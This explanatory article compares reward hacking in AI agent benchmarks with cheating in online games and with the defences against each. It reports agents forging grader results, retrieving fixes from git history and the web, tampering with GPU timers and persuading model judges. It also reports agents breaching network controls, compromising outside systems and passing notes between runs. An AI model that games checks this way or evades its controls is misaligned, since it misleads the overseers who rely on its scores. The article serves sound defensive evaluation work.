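Most flaws affected either one task or a whole benchmark, and a few of the benchmark-wide ones caused the high scores. In six of the ten benchmarks, the main flaw was a shared environment, trust in output that the agent could forge, or both. FrontierSWE, a set of very long programming tasks, had both. Its grader ran in the agent's sandbox after the agent finished, and the benchmark read the score from a folder that the agent could write to.

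These results show that agents can cheat, but they don't measure how often agents do. BenchJack could read the grader's source code and was explicitly told to break it, whereas an agent in an ordinary evaluation has a task to do and may never see that code. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that models might find some of the exploits hard to construct. BenchJack could fake a pass on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, whereas Hamin and Edelman found successful cheats in only a small fraction of real logs from that benchmark. The possibility of cheating probably matters more in training, where a model can learn any exploit it happens to find.

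### Why most patches failed

Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent patch each benchmark, using BenchJack's exploit and list of flaws. Almost all the original exploits stopped working. BenchJack then audited the patched versions and found new exploits for all ten. The share of tasks it could fake fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, the first four in this table.

| Benchmark | Faked before patching | Faked after one patch and a new audit | Main remaining weakness |
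|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web browsing) | 100% | 6% | Loose text matching |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 100% | 8% | Credit for calling a task impossible, without giving a reason |
| AgentBench (mixed tasks) | 33% | 15% | Some checks still ran in the agent's sandbox |
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 100% | 23% | Trust in test logs |
| NetArena (network management) | 99% | 69% | Agent's code ran in the grader's own process |
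| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 100% | 80% | Trust in test logs |
| SkillsBench (coding skills) | 90% | 90% | Shared sandbox |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 100% | 95% | Shared sandbox |
| MLE-bench (machine learning) | 99% | 99% | Answers recoverable from public data |
| FrontierSWE (long programming tasks) | 100% | 100% | Shared sandbox |

Terminal-Bench shows why patching a shared sandbox is difficult. The patch deleted any test files the agent might have planted and put a secret random code before and after the test output, so that the grader would ignore any text outside them. But the container's own shell produced the output, and the agent could still replace that shell and put a forged result between two genuine codes. Wang and colleagues recommend running the tests in a freshly built container that can read the agent's output but not change it.

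Terminal-Bench's maintainers made similar changes. According to Harbor's online catalogue, version 2.1 modified 26 tasks, partly to make reward hacking harder. Version 3.0 then separated the containers. Its maintainers also run a deliberately cheating agent on each proposed task before accepting it.

The patched version of SWE-bench Pro made the main working folder read-only, cut the container's network connection, and moved the program that interprets the test results out of the container to the host computer. The share of fakeable tasks fell to 23 percent, compared with 80 percent on the patched SWE-bench Verified. The remaining cases were all in Python projects, where the agent's files could still influence the test log. This is the input tampering that Everitt and colleagues describe, because the agent could affect the text the interpreting program read, though not the program itself.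 BenchJack's exploits no longer worked on any of the 465 tasks in other programming languages.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the best predictor of a lasting patch is whether the data the grader reads comes from a different user account, process or container than the agent's. They drew this conclusion after seeing results on only ten benchmarks, so it is closer to an informed explanation than a tested prediction. MLE-bench shows that isolation alone is not enough. Its patch removed the private answers from the agent's container, but BenchJack could still cheat on 74 of the 75 tasks because public data revealed the answers.

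Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle of patching and auditing on the four benchmarks that responded best. After three rounds, counting the first patch, BenchJack could fake fewer than 10 percent of the tasks on each, and none on WebArena or OSWorld. Because these four were the most promising, the result is weak evidence about the other six. Even on WebArena and OSWorld, a more capable auditor might find exploits that BenchJack missed.

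### What separation costs

A separate grader receives only what someone has arranged to send it. Harbor copies files but not running programs, so a task in which the agent must set up a web server and leave it running needs extra work. The task's author can write a script that collects evidence before the agent's container stops, but if the script runs inside that container, it again relies on programs the agent may have changed. A sidecar avoids this problem, but it is another service to build and maintain.

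Large outputs take more work to collect. Prime Intellect, whose training software can run Harbor tasks, limits the files it collects to 32 MiB per attempt by default. In its documentation, the company tells users to raise the limit for tasks that produce trained models or virtual-machine disks.

Atinafu and Cohen found that applying both protections increased the median run time by about 2 percent for an agent that changed nothing. With ordinary agents, locking the grader added 25 to 31 percent, which they attribute to more rounds of evaluation and the additional trusted checks. Blocking the test data alone added only a few percent. They ran a clean copy of the grading code and did not start a second sandbox for each attempt, so the overhead of Harbor's arrangement could be quite different.

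Delays of this size matter more in training than in a one-off evaluation because training involves many more attempts. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* describes how to use Harbor tasks for reinforcement learning, so the same choice can affect both benchmark scores and training rewards.

Separating the grader from the agent can also save work. Harbor's second sandbox can come with the grader's software already installed, which avoids failed downloads during grading. Terminal-Bench keeps the agents' outputs, so its maintainers can fix a faulty grader and grade the old outputs again. Since Terminal-Bench 4.0, the version number has shown whether a change requires new agent runs or only new grades. Closing a reward hack in the grader requires only new grades. Regrading old outputs can save a lot of computing, because each attempt may last up to eight hours.

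Some designers also give agents more access than is safest because they want realistic tasks. Terminal-Bench 3.0 leaves the internet available because its maintainers think agents show their abilities best with their full set of tools. The maintainers tell agents not to look up solutions and describe this instruction as "surprisingly effective". Separating the grader would not stop an agent that ignored the instruction. According to Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, finding solutions online was the most common form of reward hacking on version 2.0.

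## What the player or the agent is allowed to see

A wallhack only reads positions that the server has already sent to the player's machine, so it works even when the server calculates every result correctly. The server can keep a position secret only by not sending it. Agent tasks have the same problem, because a grader that the agent cannot modify will still give full marks to an answer the agent copied.

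### Valorant's fog of war

Chamberlain, in *Demolishing Wallhacks with VALORANT's Fog of War*, describes how Riot built a server that withholds enemy positions. The idea came from Riot's older game League of Legends, whose server sends an enemy's position only when the client needs to display it. Valorant's more complicated three-dimensional maps made it harder to decide who can see whom.

Before each network update, the prototype's server checked which other characters, weapons and abilities each player could see. It tested a straight line, or ray, from the player's viewpoint to the centre of each object. If something blocked the ray, the server stopped sending the player's client updates about the object and told the client to hide it. When the ray was clear again, the server sent whatever the client had missed.

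A single ray was not enough to check whether a player could see an opponent, because a door or ledge can cover the middle of a body and leave a shoulder in view. In playtests, some opponents appeared late or stayed invisible, which Chamberlain calls a new and extreme form of peeker's advantage.

The next version used ten rays. Eight went to the corners of the box around the character, one to its centre and one to its own camera position. This worked better, but at some spots on the map every ray still missed an exposed part of the body. Each check also took ten times as much computation, and a ten-player match needed more than 350 checks per frame.

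Latency caused a separate problem. If the server waits until an opponent is visible before sending the position, the position arrives late. Chamberlain therefore stretched the box to cover where the character was about to be:

extra length = speed × look-ahead time

The look-ahead time is longer than the expected network delay. For example, a look-ahead of 100 milliseconds adds 40 centimetres for a character running at 4 metres a second.

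The final version kept the look-ahead but replaced the rays with a method from computer graphics. Before the game ships, a program divides the map into small cells and records in a table which cells are visible from each other. During a match, the server looks up the player's and opponent's cells in that table. The table counts two cells as visible if any part of one is visible from any part of the other, so errors make the server send too much information rather than too little.

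The prototype took 50 percent of the server's frame time, which in effect cut the server from 128 updates a second to 64. The finished system takes less than 2 percent. Some of that saving came from shortcuts, such as assuming that a visible character stays visible for a moment and that a weapon is visible whenever its owner is.

Withholding information also created bugs. If an enemy started defusing the bomb out of sight, a player who then came round the corner saw the enemy standing in a default pose, because the client had never received the message that defusing had begun. Riot had to build a standard way to bring clients up to date.

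A wallhack can still reveal an opponent just before they appear. The look-ahead, the generous table and the assumption that visible characters stay visible all cause the server to send some positions early. A shorter look-ahead would reduce the leak, but opponents would again appear late for players with slow connections. Chamberlain writes that the system "drastically reduces" how long positions are exposed, but does not publish a figure.

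### Where agents find answers

An agent environment does not need to send anything early, because a coding agent waits for each reply. Deciding what to withhold is harder than in a game. Valorant's server can calculate whether a wall separates two characters, but no similar calculation can identify every web page that gives away the solution to a bug. Leaked answers also stay useful for as long as the benchmark uses the task, whereas a character's position in Valorant is out of date within seconds.

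Many coding tasks come from bugs that a project's maintainers have already fixed. The benchmark's designers restore the code to its state before the fix, but git, the system that records every change to the code, may still contain the fix. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro by Datacurve, which publishes the competing benchmark DeepSWE. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 cheated in more than 12 percent of the runs that Datacurve reviewed. The fix was available in the git history, but most other models did not use it.

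Answers can also be in other files in the sandbox. CAISI found that it had accidentally left the solution to a security challenge in a configuration file, where agents discovered it. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) deliberately left the correct labels for an evaluation file in the workspace where agents built machine-learning models. After each round, a simulated user reported the agents' score on that file and asked for a higher one. The agents exploited the labels in 403 of 1,326 runs, mostly by copying them or training on them.

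In a smaller preliminary test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 100 percent on the visible file in all ten runs but averaged about 81 percent on hidden examples. The repeated requests probably inflated these rates. In a separate comparison, the first exploit came at about round 20 on average, but at round 4 under more intense pressure.

The web is the largest source of answers. CAISI's *Background* cites a finding by the evaluation company Scale AI that blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered models' performance by about 15 percent. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists searching the internet for solutions as a common form of cheating in the institute's cybersecurity tests. Every model the institute tested tried to cheat in some way at least some of the time.

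Sometimes the sandbox gives an agent a reason to search for an existing solution. Jain describes a task about a 2019 bug in the program jq. The sandbox contained a version of jq that already included the fix, so the agent could not reproduce the bug. It inferred that someone had already solved the problem and started looking for the solution.

### CAISI's count of successful cheats

CAISI wanted to know how often such shortcuts had affected its own past evaluations. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that several AI models reviewed each transcript, with the intended solution to hand, and rated their confidence in any cheating they found from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people checked every successful cheat. Hamin and Edelman give these rates:

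| Benchmark | What the models did | Category | Share of logs with a successful cheat (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security challenges) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code just for the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
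| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the server without using the intended vulnerability | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

Solution contamination is CAISI's term for answer leakage, in which the agent gets information it would not have in the realistic setting the task imitates. Withholding information can prevent this leakage but does little about grader gaming, which has the highest rate in the table.

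The rates are lower bounds because the human checks removed false alarms but could not recover cheats that the AI reviewers had missed. They also rest on few cases. Five models each attempted 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks once, and the two rates for that benchmark come from two successful lookups by o3 and five grader-gaming solutions by o4-mini. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI examined on Cybench tried to guess the answer to at least one of the 40 challenges, and no guess was right.

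In Jain's tests, newer models gained more from leaked answers. Jain ran SWE-bench Pro normally and then with the git history removed and internet access restricted. Claude Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and that of Composer 2.5, from Jain's company, Cursor, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. The GPT models generally had smaller drops, which did not increase in the same way with newer models, so capability alone does not explain the effect.

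Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the fix in 63 percent of its successes, and those cases made up about 55 percentage points of its score, but it lost only 14 points when it could no longer retrieve the fix. It could apparently have solved most of those tasks anyway, either through skill or because it remembered the fix from training.

### Poolside's successive layers

One weekend, a model that the AI company Poolside was training jumped by 20 percent on SWE-bench Pro, to about 64 percent. That would have put it first on the public leaderboard, ahead of much larger models, but its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, traced the rise to git history, where the model had found the official fixes.

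After Poolside removed the later history, the agent looked for the original projects on GitHub, where they are hosted. Blocking GitHub was awkward because the software that set up and graded the tasks also needed it, and programmers have good reasons to read the code of libraries they use. The block helped on the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, but agents also searched web archives, another code-hosting site and package registries, which distribute published versions of software. Not all of these searches succeeded.

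Adams and colleagues conclude that changes to a benchmark cannot stop this kind of reward hacking while the agent has network access, because a copy of the answer will always exist somewhere. They support this with examples but give no rates for the later layers. Running the agent offline remains an option, but they reject it because some tasks need the network and because they want to measure how well the agent searches the web.

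### Closing the leaks

**Removing history.** *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes deleting only the history that follows the original bug report. The agent keeps the earlier history, which a programmer fixing the bug at the time would also have had. Jain's stricter set-up deletes all the history and restores it for grading. The agent loses useful context this way, but partial deletion is easy to get wrong. Adams and colleagues found that SWE-bench Multilingual had removed other branches of its projects but left labels, called tags, that could still lead to the fix.

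A separate grader keeps the tests away from the agent while it works. But the tests still have to run the agent's code, and that code may be able to read expected answers stored on the same machine. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a framework called SplitBench. In one example task, the agent extends a small programming language so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" gives "ace". SplitBench sends "abcdef" and the instruction to the machine that runs the agent's code, and a trusted program elsewhere compares the reply with "ace". Like Valorant's server, SplitBench sends only what the other side needs. Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks, and SplitBench agreed with the original graders on 98.7 percent of attempts.

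**Restricting the network.** CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a new policy under which coding evaluations run fully offline, while cybersecurity evaluations allow package installation and access to a list of approved sites. Jain's set-up also allows package registries, but a registry can contain the answer. In CAISI's logs, o3 sometimes installed the latest version of a library and read the fix there, so designers who allow registries also need to control which versions an agent can download.

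An approved service can also have security flaws. Houlamy and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got past network controls by exploiting vulnerabilities in a package server they were allowed to use. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face while looking for material related to their tasks. Agents had earlier used the same server to leave notes for one another between runs.

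Some designers filter content as well as sites. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a web-search agent with a filter that flags searches and page requests mentioning benchmarks. A model then checks whether the returned page closely matches the question, so a few shared keywords do not count as a leak.

**Using private or new tasks.** Sealing the sandbox does not help if the model learned the answer in training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Tasks from non-public code are less likely to have been in the training data. Jain prefers them because agents can use their tools as they would in real work. DeepSWE uses public projects but has people write new problems and tests for them, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. Such tasks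 become less secure once they are published and people post solutions, so a public benchmark needs a steady supply of new ones.

### The conflict with realistic work

Programmers search the web, read old versions of code and copy ideas from other projects, so an agent that does the same may be working well. On a Terminal-Bench task involving a program that simulates light, Poolside's agent found a well-known small program of the same kind on its author's website. The agent drew inspiration from it but did not copy it directly. Adams and colleagues do not consider such cases outright cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is an important engineering skill.

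CAISI's instructions for CVE-Bench originally forbade agents from looking up any further information about a vulnerability. CAISI decided this was too broad, because human security researchers often download the target's source code to inspect it. The new rule explicitly allows agents to do this but still forbids looking up outside analyses of the vulnerability or ready-made attacks.

Rules like these preserve access to the web, but they work only if the agent follows them. In one comparison by Chen and colleagues, explicitly telling the agent not to exploit the labels reduced the rate of exploitation from 100 to 8.3 percent. When Poolside added a similar instruction, the behaviour became less common but did not stop. A game developer would not rely on asking players to ignore positions that their computers had already received.

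The right restriction depends on what the score should measure. An offline sandbox works for testing whether a model can fix a bug unaided, although it may understate what the model could do in real work. If web research is part of the skill being tested, newly written tasks work better because the agent can search freely without finding a finished answer.

### How scores reveal hidden tests

An agent that receives a score and can try again can learn about hidden tests without seeing them. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analyses this problem in machine-learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see how many match a set of hidden labels. Each score reveals a little about the labels. The paper shows that an entrant who combines random guesses according to their scores can rise on the leaderboard while doing no better than chance on new data. With *k* submissions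 and *n* hidden labels, the error in the leaderboard score can grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*).

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The worst possible error then grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so even a very large number reveals little. Such attacks may be rare in practice. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition, the rankings barely changed, because the entrants had not overfitted much.

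AI agents can tune their work to a repeated test without being told to cheat. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three models repeatedly rewrite small programs for a graphics chip. Gallego measured each new version's speed and correctness in a fixed group of settings and kept it if its score improved, then tested the final programs in a setting that had not been used to select them. Of the 53 programs that had become faster in the measured settings, 16 did not show the improvement in the new one. Two of the 16 had reached the limits of the hardware, but most contained code tuned to the measured settings, and two gave wrong results in the new setting.

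Three of Gallego's task descriptions accidentally named the held-out setting. The models wrote special code for that setting in four programs, which passed the final test. When Gallego removed the names and repeated the experiment, the models wrote no such code.

Gallego also proves that a single bit of feedback per round, such as whether a program beat the previous best, can be enough to inflate a score. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) found that this danger is small in ordinary machine-learning research. Their agents performed as well with one-bit feedback as with full scores, and overfit little. The agents overfit seriously when they could read the validation data and were told to maximize the score at all costs.

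Bertran and colleagues also calculate how far off a score could be under one-bit feedback. With 5,000 hidden examples and up to 50 submissions, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. The calculation assumes the examples are a random sample. A coding task may have only a few dozen hand-picked tests, so it has no comparable guarantee.

Detailed feedback can reveal an answer at once. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes held-out tests whose failure messages contained the exact expected output, so an agent could get the answer by running the tests again. *BackendForge* (2026) gives agents only a pass or fail result and the stage of any failure. Even this limited feedback raised the number of tasks DeepSeek V4 Pro solved from 2 to 7 out of 56, though the extra successes may have come from honest debugging.

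Withholding all feedback is a drawback on long projects, where engineers normally test as they go. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) notes that without feedback, the instructions might have to be unrealistically specific. Most of its tasks therefore include visible tests that agents can run freely, with stricter hidden tests reserved for the final score. In reinforcement learning, the reward for each attempt is feedback from the hidden tests, so an independent check needs tests that never contribute to the reward.

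## Checking results instead of believing reports

Even when an agent cannot access the grader or the answers, its code, like a player's moves, comes from a machine that the grader or server should not trust. Some checks are approximate and take little computation, while others repeat all of the work.

### Limits on speed

A Half-Life client reports how much time each of its messages covers. If the server accepted any figure, a player could move faster by reporting more time than had passed. Unreal Engine, a widely used toolkit for building games, offers a check that compares the client's timestamps with the server's clock. When the client gets ahead, the server counts almost no time for the client's next moves until the two agree again.

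Network trouble also makes timestamps drift, so developers choose how much drift to ignore. According to Unreal Engine's documentation for this setting, *float MovementTimeDiscrepancyDriftAllowance*, a higher tolerance causes fewer false alarms, but the server misses any tampering below it and corrects only the excess above it. With a tolerance of 5 percent, a client running 10 percent fast still gains 5 percent. The server also keeps a running total of the time difference, which its corrections do not reset. According to the documentation, a large total suggests tampering, because network faults tend to cause only occasional spikes.

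### Replaying the player's inputs

Replay can catch changes to a game that a speed limit would miss. In *Accountable Virtual Machines*, Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues built a replay system and tested it on the shooter Counter-Strike. Each player runs the game inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, which records inputs, network messages and the exact timing of events. Another player later feeds the recording into a clean copy of the game. If the copy's messages differ from the recorded ones, someone has altered the original game.

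A cheater could alter the recording too. To guard against this, each log entry includes a hash that depends on all earlier entries, and every message the machine sends carries a signed copy of the latest hash. The other players keep these signed hashes, so if a cheater later changes the log, it will no longer match them. The auditor does not have to trust any software on the cheater's machine.

Haeberlen and colleagues examined 26 cheats from the internet and concluded that replay would detect them all. They ran four of the cheats, and the audits detected each one and cleared the honest players. Recording lowered the frame rate by 13 percent and produced about 148 MB of compressed log per hour. Checking 1,987 seconds of play took 1,977 seconds of replay.

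Replay cannot detect an aimbot that forges mouse and keyboard input, because ordinary devices do not sign what they send. It also reproduces any bug in the game, so a player who exploits one passes the audit. Rerunning a faulty grader would likewise give the same wrong score.

### Whether an honest client could have sent it

Replay needs a record of every input. Bethea, Cochran and Reiter (2010), in *Server-side Verification of Client Behavior in Online Games*, removed that requirement. Their verifier has only the messages that passed between client and server, and it determines whether any player using the approved client could have produced them. In symbols, it looks for player inputs *u*₁…*u*ₙ such that

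*C*(*u*₁…*u*ₙ; *s*₁…*s*ₙ) = *m*₁…*m*ₙ

where *C* is the approved client program, *s* stands for the messages the server sent and *m* for the messages it received. If no such inputs exist, the player has altered the client.

The verifier searches by symbolic execution. It runs the program with unknown values in place of the inputs and records the conditions for taking each path through the code. Another program, called a constraint solver, then checks whether any inputs could satisfy those conditions and produce the actual messages.

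The researchers wrote a game called Cap-Man, similar to Pac-Man, to test this. Its client tracks the player's position and bombs, which is against normal practice. A bomb explodes between 3 and 15 rounds after the player sets it, and the client reports only the explosion. If the client reports an explosion in round 40, an honest player must have stood on the bomb's square between rounds 25 and 37. If the reported positions rule that out, the report is false. Programmers usually write such checks by hand and can miss one, as Lehtonen did deliberately in the guessing game. The verifier here derives them from the client's code.

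In a 2011 journal article with the same title, Bethea and colleagues tested Cap-Man and two existing games, including XPilot, which has about 150,000 lines of code. Each XPilot round took an average of 8.6 seconds to check, so checking a minute of play took nearly five hours. An optimization specific to XPilot cut the time to about 54 milliseconds for 90 percent of rounds, though the rest still took seconds. Cap-Man, with only 1,000 lines, took between 0.3 and 0.8 seconds per round. The researchers suggest checking matches afterwards, and perhaps only those of winners or suspected cheaters.

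The other game was TetriNET, a multiplayer version of Tetris. Its client could leave a piece's vertical position out of most messages because the verifier could compute it from the column and rotation. This reduced the data sent by up to 40 percent without slowing verification.

Cochran and Reiter later sped up the search in *Toward Online Verification of Client Behavior in Distributed Applications* by starting with the paths that real play usually takes through the code. For TetriNET, the average check took less than the 1.6 seconds between messages, although a few took more than 100 seconds. Confirming that a client cheated is still slow, because the verifier has to rule out every innocent explanation.

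The method causes no false alarms as long as symbolic execution covers the whole program. But it accepts anything an honest client could have sent, so it misses wallhacks and most bots. It would also be hard to apply to a coding agent, which has no approved client and may write and run almost any program. A grader therefore usually has to check the agent's output instead of how the agent produced it.

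### Timing code that can change the clock

Writing fast code for graphics processors (GPUs) looks easy to grade. The agent receives a reference program and writes a faster one. The grader then compares the two programs' outputs on sample inputs and measures the speed. KernelBench, a 2025 benchmark, has 250 main tasks of this kind. A kernel here is a program that runs on a GPU, not the core of an operating system.

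A simple grader loads the submitted code into the same running program as its timer and output check, so the code may be able to replace the timing function or find the expected answer in memory. Even an unaltered timer can be wrong, because the main processor sends work to the GPU and continues without waiting for it to finish. A timer that covers only one queue of GPU work also misses anything the submission puts in another queue.

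*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model that learned to exploit the timing loophole during reinforcement learning. Of 250 programs it generated, 82 used the loophole, for an apparent overall speedup of 18 times. *Kevin* (2025), another training project, found a fault in the correctness check. The grader ran the reference program first and left its output in memory, so a submission that computed only part of the answer could pick up the rest. Running the submission before the reference program fixed this.

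Sakana AI had to correct its results in 2025 after reporting large speedups from a system called AI CUDA Engineer. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) reports that the speedups came from loopholes and that a hardened benchmark followed. The KernelBench team also revised its benchmark. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* warns that new exploits keep appearing after the team patches the known ones, and recommends inspecting every high score.

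By 2026, designers were adding checks around the timer. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 235-task benchmark from the chip maker NVIDIA. Each submission runs in its own process, and the grader prepares the reference outputs separately. Every timed run gets a fresh copy of the inputs at a new memory address, which makes it harder to reuse an earlier answer. The grader also verifies that the timing functions have not changed, which suggests that the timer still shares a process with the submission. These checks and a model that reviewed the code rejected 589 submissions from NVIDIA's own optimizing agents, or 14.5 percent of the total.

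The benchmark also calculates a physical speed limit for each task:

shortest possible time = the larger of (calculations ÷ peak calculation rate) and (data moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

A submission that beats this limit triggers an audit, much as an impossible speed would in a game. Beating the limit doesn't prove cheating, because the formula uses only the size of the data, and a legitimate program may use a shortcut that depends on the values.

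Other 2026 projects use similar measures. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) describes refilling the inputs and checking the output on every timed call, which stopped agents from returning stored answers. *CANN Bench* (2026) rejects any run whose timing tools can no longer be trusted. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) combines isolation and code inspection with instructions to the agent, but does not count the instructions as enforcement.

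*RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) moves the timer out of the process. It installs the submitted code in a complete AI system, and a separate program sends that system requests and times the replies. Another test checks whether the system's answers are still accurate. If the submission hides work in another queue, either the reply arrives later or the answer is wrong. This design seems sounder, but each of the 31 tasks needs a working copy of the surrounding software.

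Moving the timer would not stop every exploit. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) collects 15 publicly reported ways to cheat on KernelBench. Eleven attack the timing or correctness checks. The other four exploit the tasks themselves, for example through predictable statistics in the inputs, and would presumably work no matter which machine ran the timer.

### Checking a proof from an untrusted source

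Comparing outputs on sample inputs can miss an error on some other input, but a mathematical proof can rule out errors on all of them. A computer can check the proof, so people don't have to trust its author. In a proof language such as Lean, each step must follow from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules, and the checker goes through the steps one at a time. This takes no ingenuity, though finding the proof may take a great deal. The checker, which people do have to trust, can therefore be a small program, even if the proof is enormous and comes from an agent with a record of cheating. Anderson wanted a small reference monitor for much the same reason.

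The grader must keep its own copy of the theorem and reject any proof that adds assumptions, since a false assumption can be used to prove anything.

People still have to decide whether the theorem is the one they meant to prove. Suppose a theorem about a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the proof is valid. Somebody has to notice that the output should also contain the same items as the input.

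*LARK* (2026) applies proof checking to GPU code. The task fixes the theorem before anyone has seen the submitted program, and Lean checks every proof that an agent writes. An agent's mistake can make a proof fail, but it cannot produce a certificate for the wrong theorem. A successful proof establishes that the program is equivalent to the reference, its parallel threads do not interfere with each other, and it finishes without faults. The equivalence holds for exact arithmetic, but real GPUs round their results. The proof does not establish whether the rounding errors are acceptable or how fast the program runs.

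### Judges that read the submission

Replay, client verification, external timing and proof checking follow much the same rule: accept data in a narrow format, recompute whatever can be recomputed, and run submitted code only where it has no access to the score. A narrow format is difficult to require when the submission is an essay or a research report. Benchmark designers often have a language model grade such work, and the model has to read free text.

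A model judge receives its instructions and the submission together as text. It has been trained to follow instructions, and nothing in the format forces it to treat the submission only as material to grade. A submission can therefore try to sway the judge by addressing it directly or by claiming to meet every requirement. Wang and colleagues include this weakness among their eight flaw classes and cite work by Raina and others showing that adversarial text can exploit model judges. Game servers avoid the problem because a field that records a button press can't hold persuasive text.

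Marking the submission clearly as data may help, but limiting what the judge can decide is safer. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) uses an ordinary program to analyse each submission first. Only submissions that pass go to a GPT-5 judge, which looks for known kinds of reward hacking and can also flag unfamiliar ones. A submission that fools the judge still has to pass the other checks, which would not be there if the judge's opinion were the whole score.

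In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues turn a judge's most confident findings into fixed rules, which persuasive text cannot influence. Their system also uses expert-written rules and hardware-limit checks. In three live GPU-programming competitions, hacked submissions fell from 3.45 percent of the total to 0.37 percent after they introduced the system. The result is encouraging, but it covers the whole system and does not show how often a submission misled the judge. Entrants may also have changed their behaviour during the 32 days, and the count excludes hacks that nobody noticed.

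### Cost, noise and tasks with no cheap check

Repeating all the work can double the amount of computation, and measuring speed takes many repetitions. SOL-ExecBench measures each submission's speed 150 times for every set of inputs. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest auditing only parts of a long recording, but an unchecked part may contain a change that affects everything after it. They recommend spot checks where cheating is likely to recur and a single case does little harm. A large benchmark might meet those conditions, but training meets them less well because each missed cheat earns a reward that makes the next one more likely.

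Checking a result by recomputing it is also harder when a correct program gives slightly different answers each time. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the total, and parallel GPU threads may finish in a different order on every run. The grader has to allow some error, which gives an agent room to cheat. The most common hack in SOL-ExecBench, with 259 submissions, was to calculate at lower precision than the task required.

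Lin and colleagues set the tolerance by running the reference program repeatedly on random inputs and adding a 25 percent margin. Huang and colleagues doubt that any test of a program in isolation can set the tolerance correctly. In one of their cases, the generated code passed all its unit tests, but its small errors built up over dozens of layers and thousands of steps until the AI model did worse on a set of maths problems. How much error is acceptable depends on the system that uses the code.

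Counter-Strike's replay avoided such differences by recording the exact timing of events, and this timing information made up 59 percent of the replay data. The replay was also limited to one processor core. Recording a GPU's thousands of threads in the same detail would probably be impractical.

The results of many agent tasks can't be checked easily. If an agent submits a report on an experiment, a grader can rerun the code and compare the numbers, but someone still has to judge whether the experiment answered the question.

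## Integrity checks on the player's machine and the contest in the kernel

A server that recalculates every result can't stop a wallhack or an aimbot, because neither needs the server to accept anything false. Game companies therefore also inspect the player's machine. Koskinas, who directs the anti-cheat team at Riot Games, describes the company's experience with this in *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space*. Cheaters in Riot's games now mostly read the game's memory or automate their aim. In mid-2026 they affected about 0.7 percent of ranked PC matches in Valorant and League of Legends.

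The need for inspection depends partly on what the server sends. Koskinas notes that hardware for reading a game's memory isn't very useful in League of Legends, because the client holds little extra information. Valorant's server has to send some positions early, which gives cheaters more to find.

### Checks in order of privilege

The simplest check, which Lehtonen rated lowest for resistance to tampering, looks for changes to the game's files. *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit* (Dorner and Klausner, 2024) describes how Easy Anti-Cheat, a system that many games use, does this. It downloads a signed list of valid signatures and checks each file against the list when the game opens it. A player with an altered file can't play online. But the check covers only the copy on disk, so cheats changed the game after it had loaded into memory.

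Anti-cheat systems then began checking memory too. They hash parts of the running game and look for code that doesn't belong to any program they recognize. BattlEye, another widely used system, also checks the names of running programs and compares what it finds in memory with patterns from known cheats, much as antivirus software does. A cheat that nobody has catalogued has no pattern to match, which matters more now that people can ask an AI coding agent to write a cheat. Koskinas reports that Riot finds more cheats than ever and that many are unique to one user.

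All these checks depend on Windows for their information. Windows runs ordinary programs in user mode, which keeps them apart from each other, but code in the kernel can inspect and change everything. A cheat in the kernel can intercept an anti-cheat program's request for information and return a result that hides the cheat. Anti-cheat companies responded by installing drivers, programs that run in the kernel and usually operate a device.

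Windows normally loads only drivers with a valid digital signature, but some signed drivers for keyboards and other devices have security flaws that cheat makers exploit to get their own code into the kernel. Anti-cheat systems keep lists of vulnerable drivers and either block them or refuse to start the game. According to Koskinas, cheaters have hundreds to choose from, and Microsoft can't block many of them without disrupting people who use the devices.

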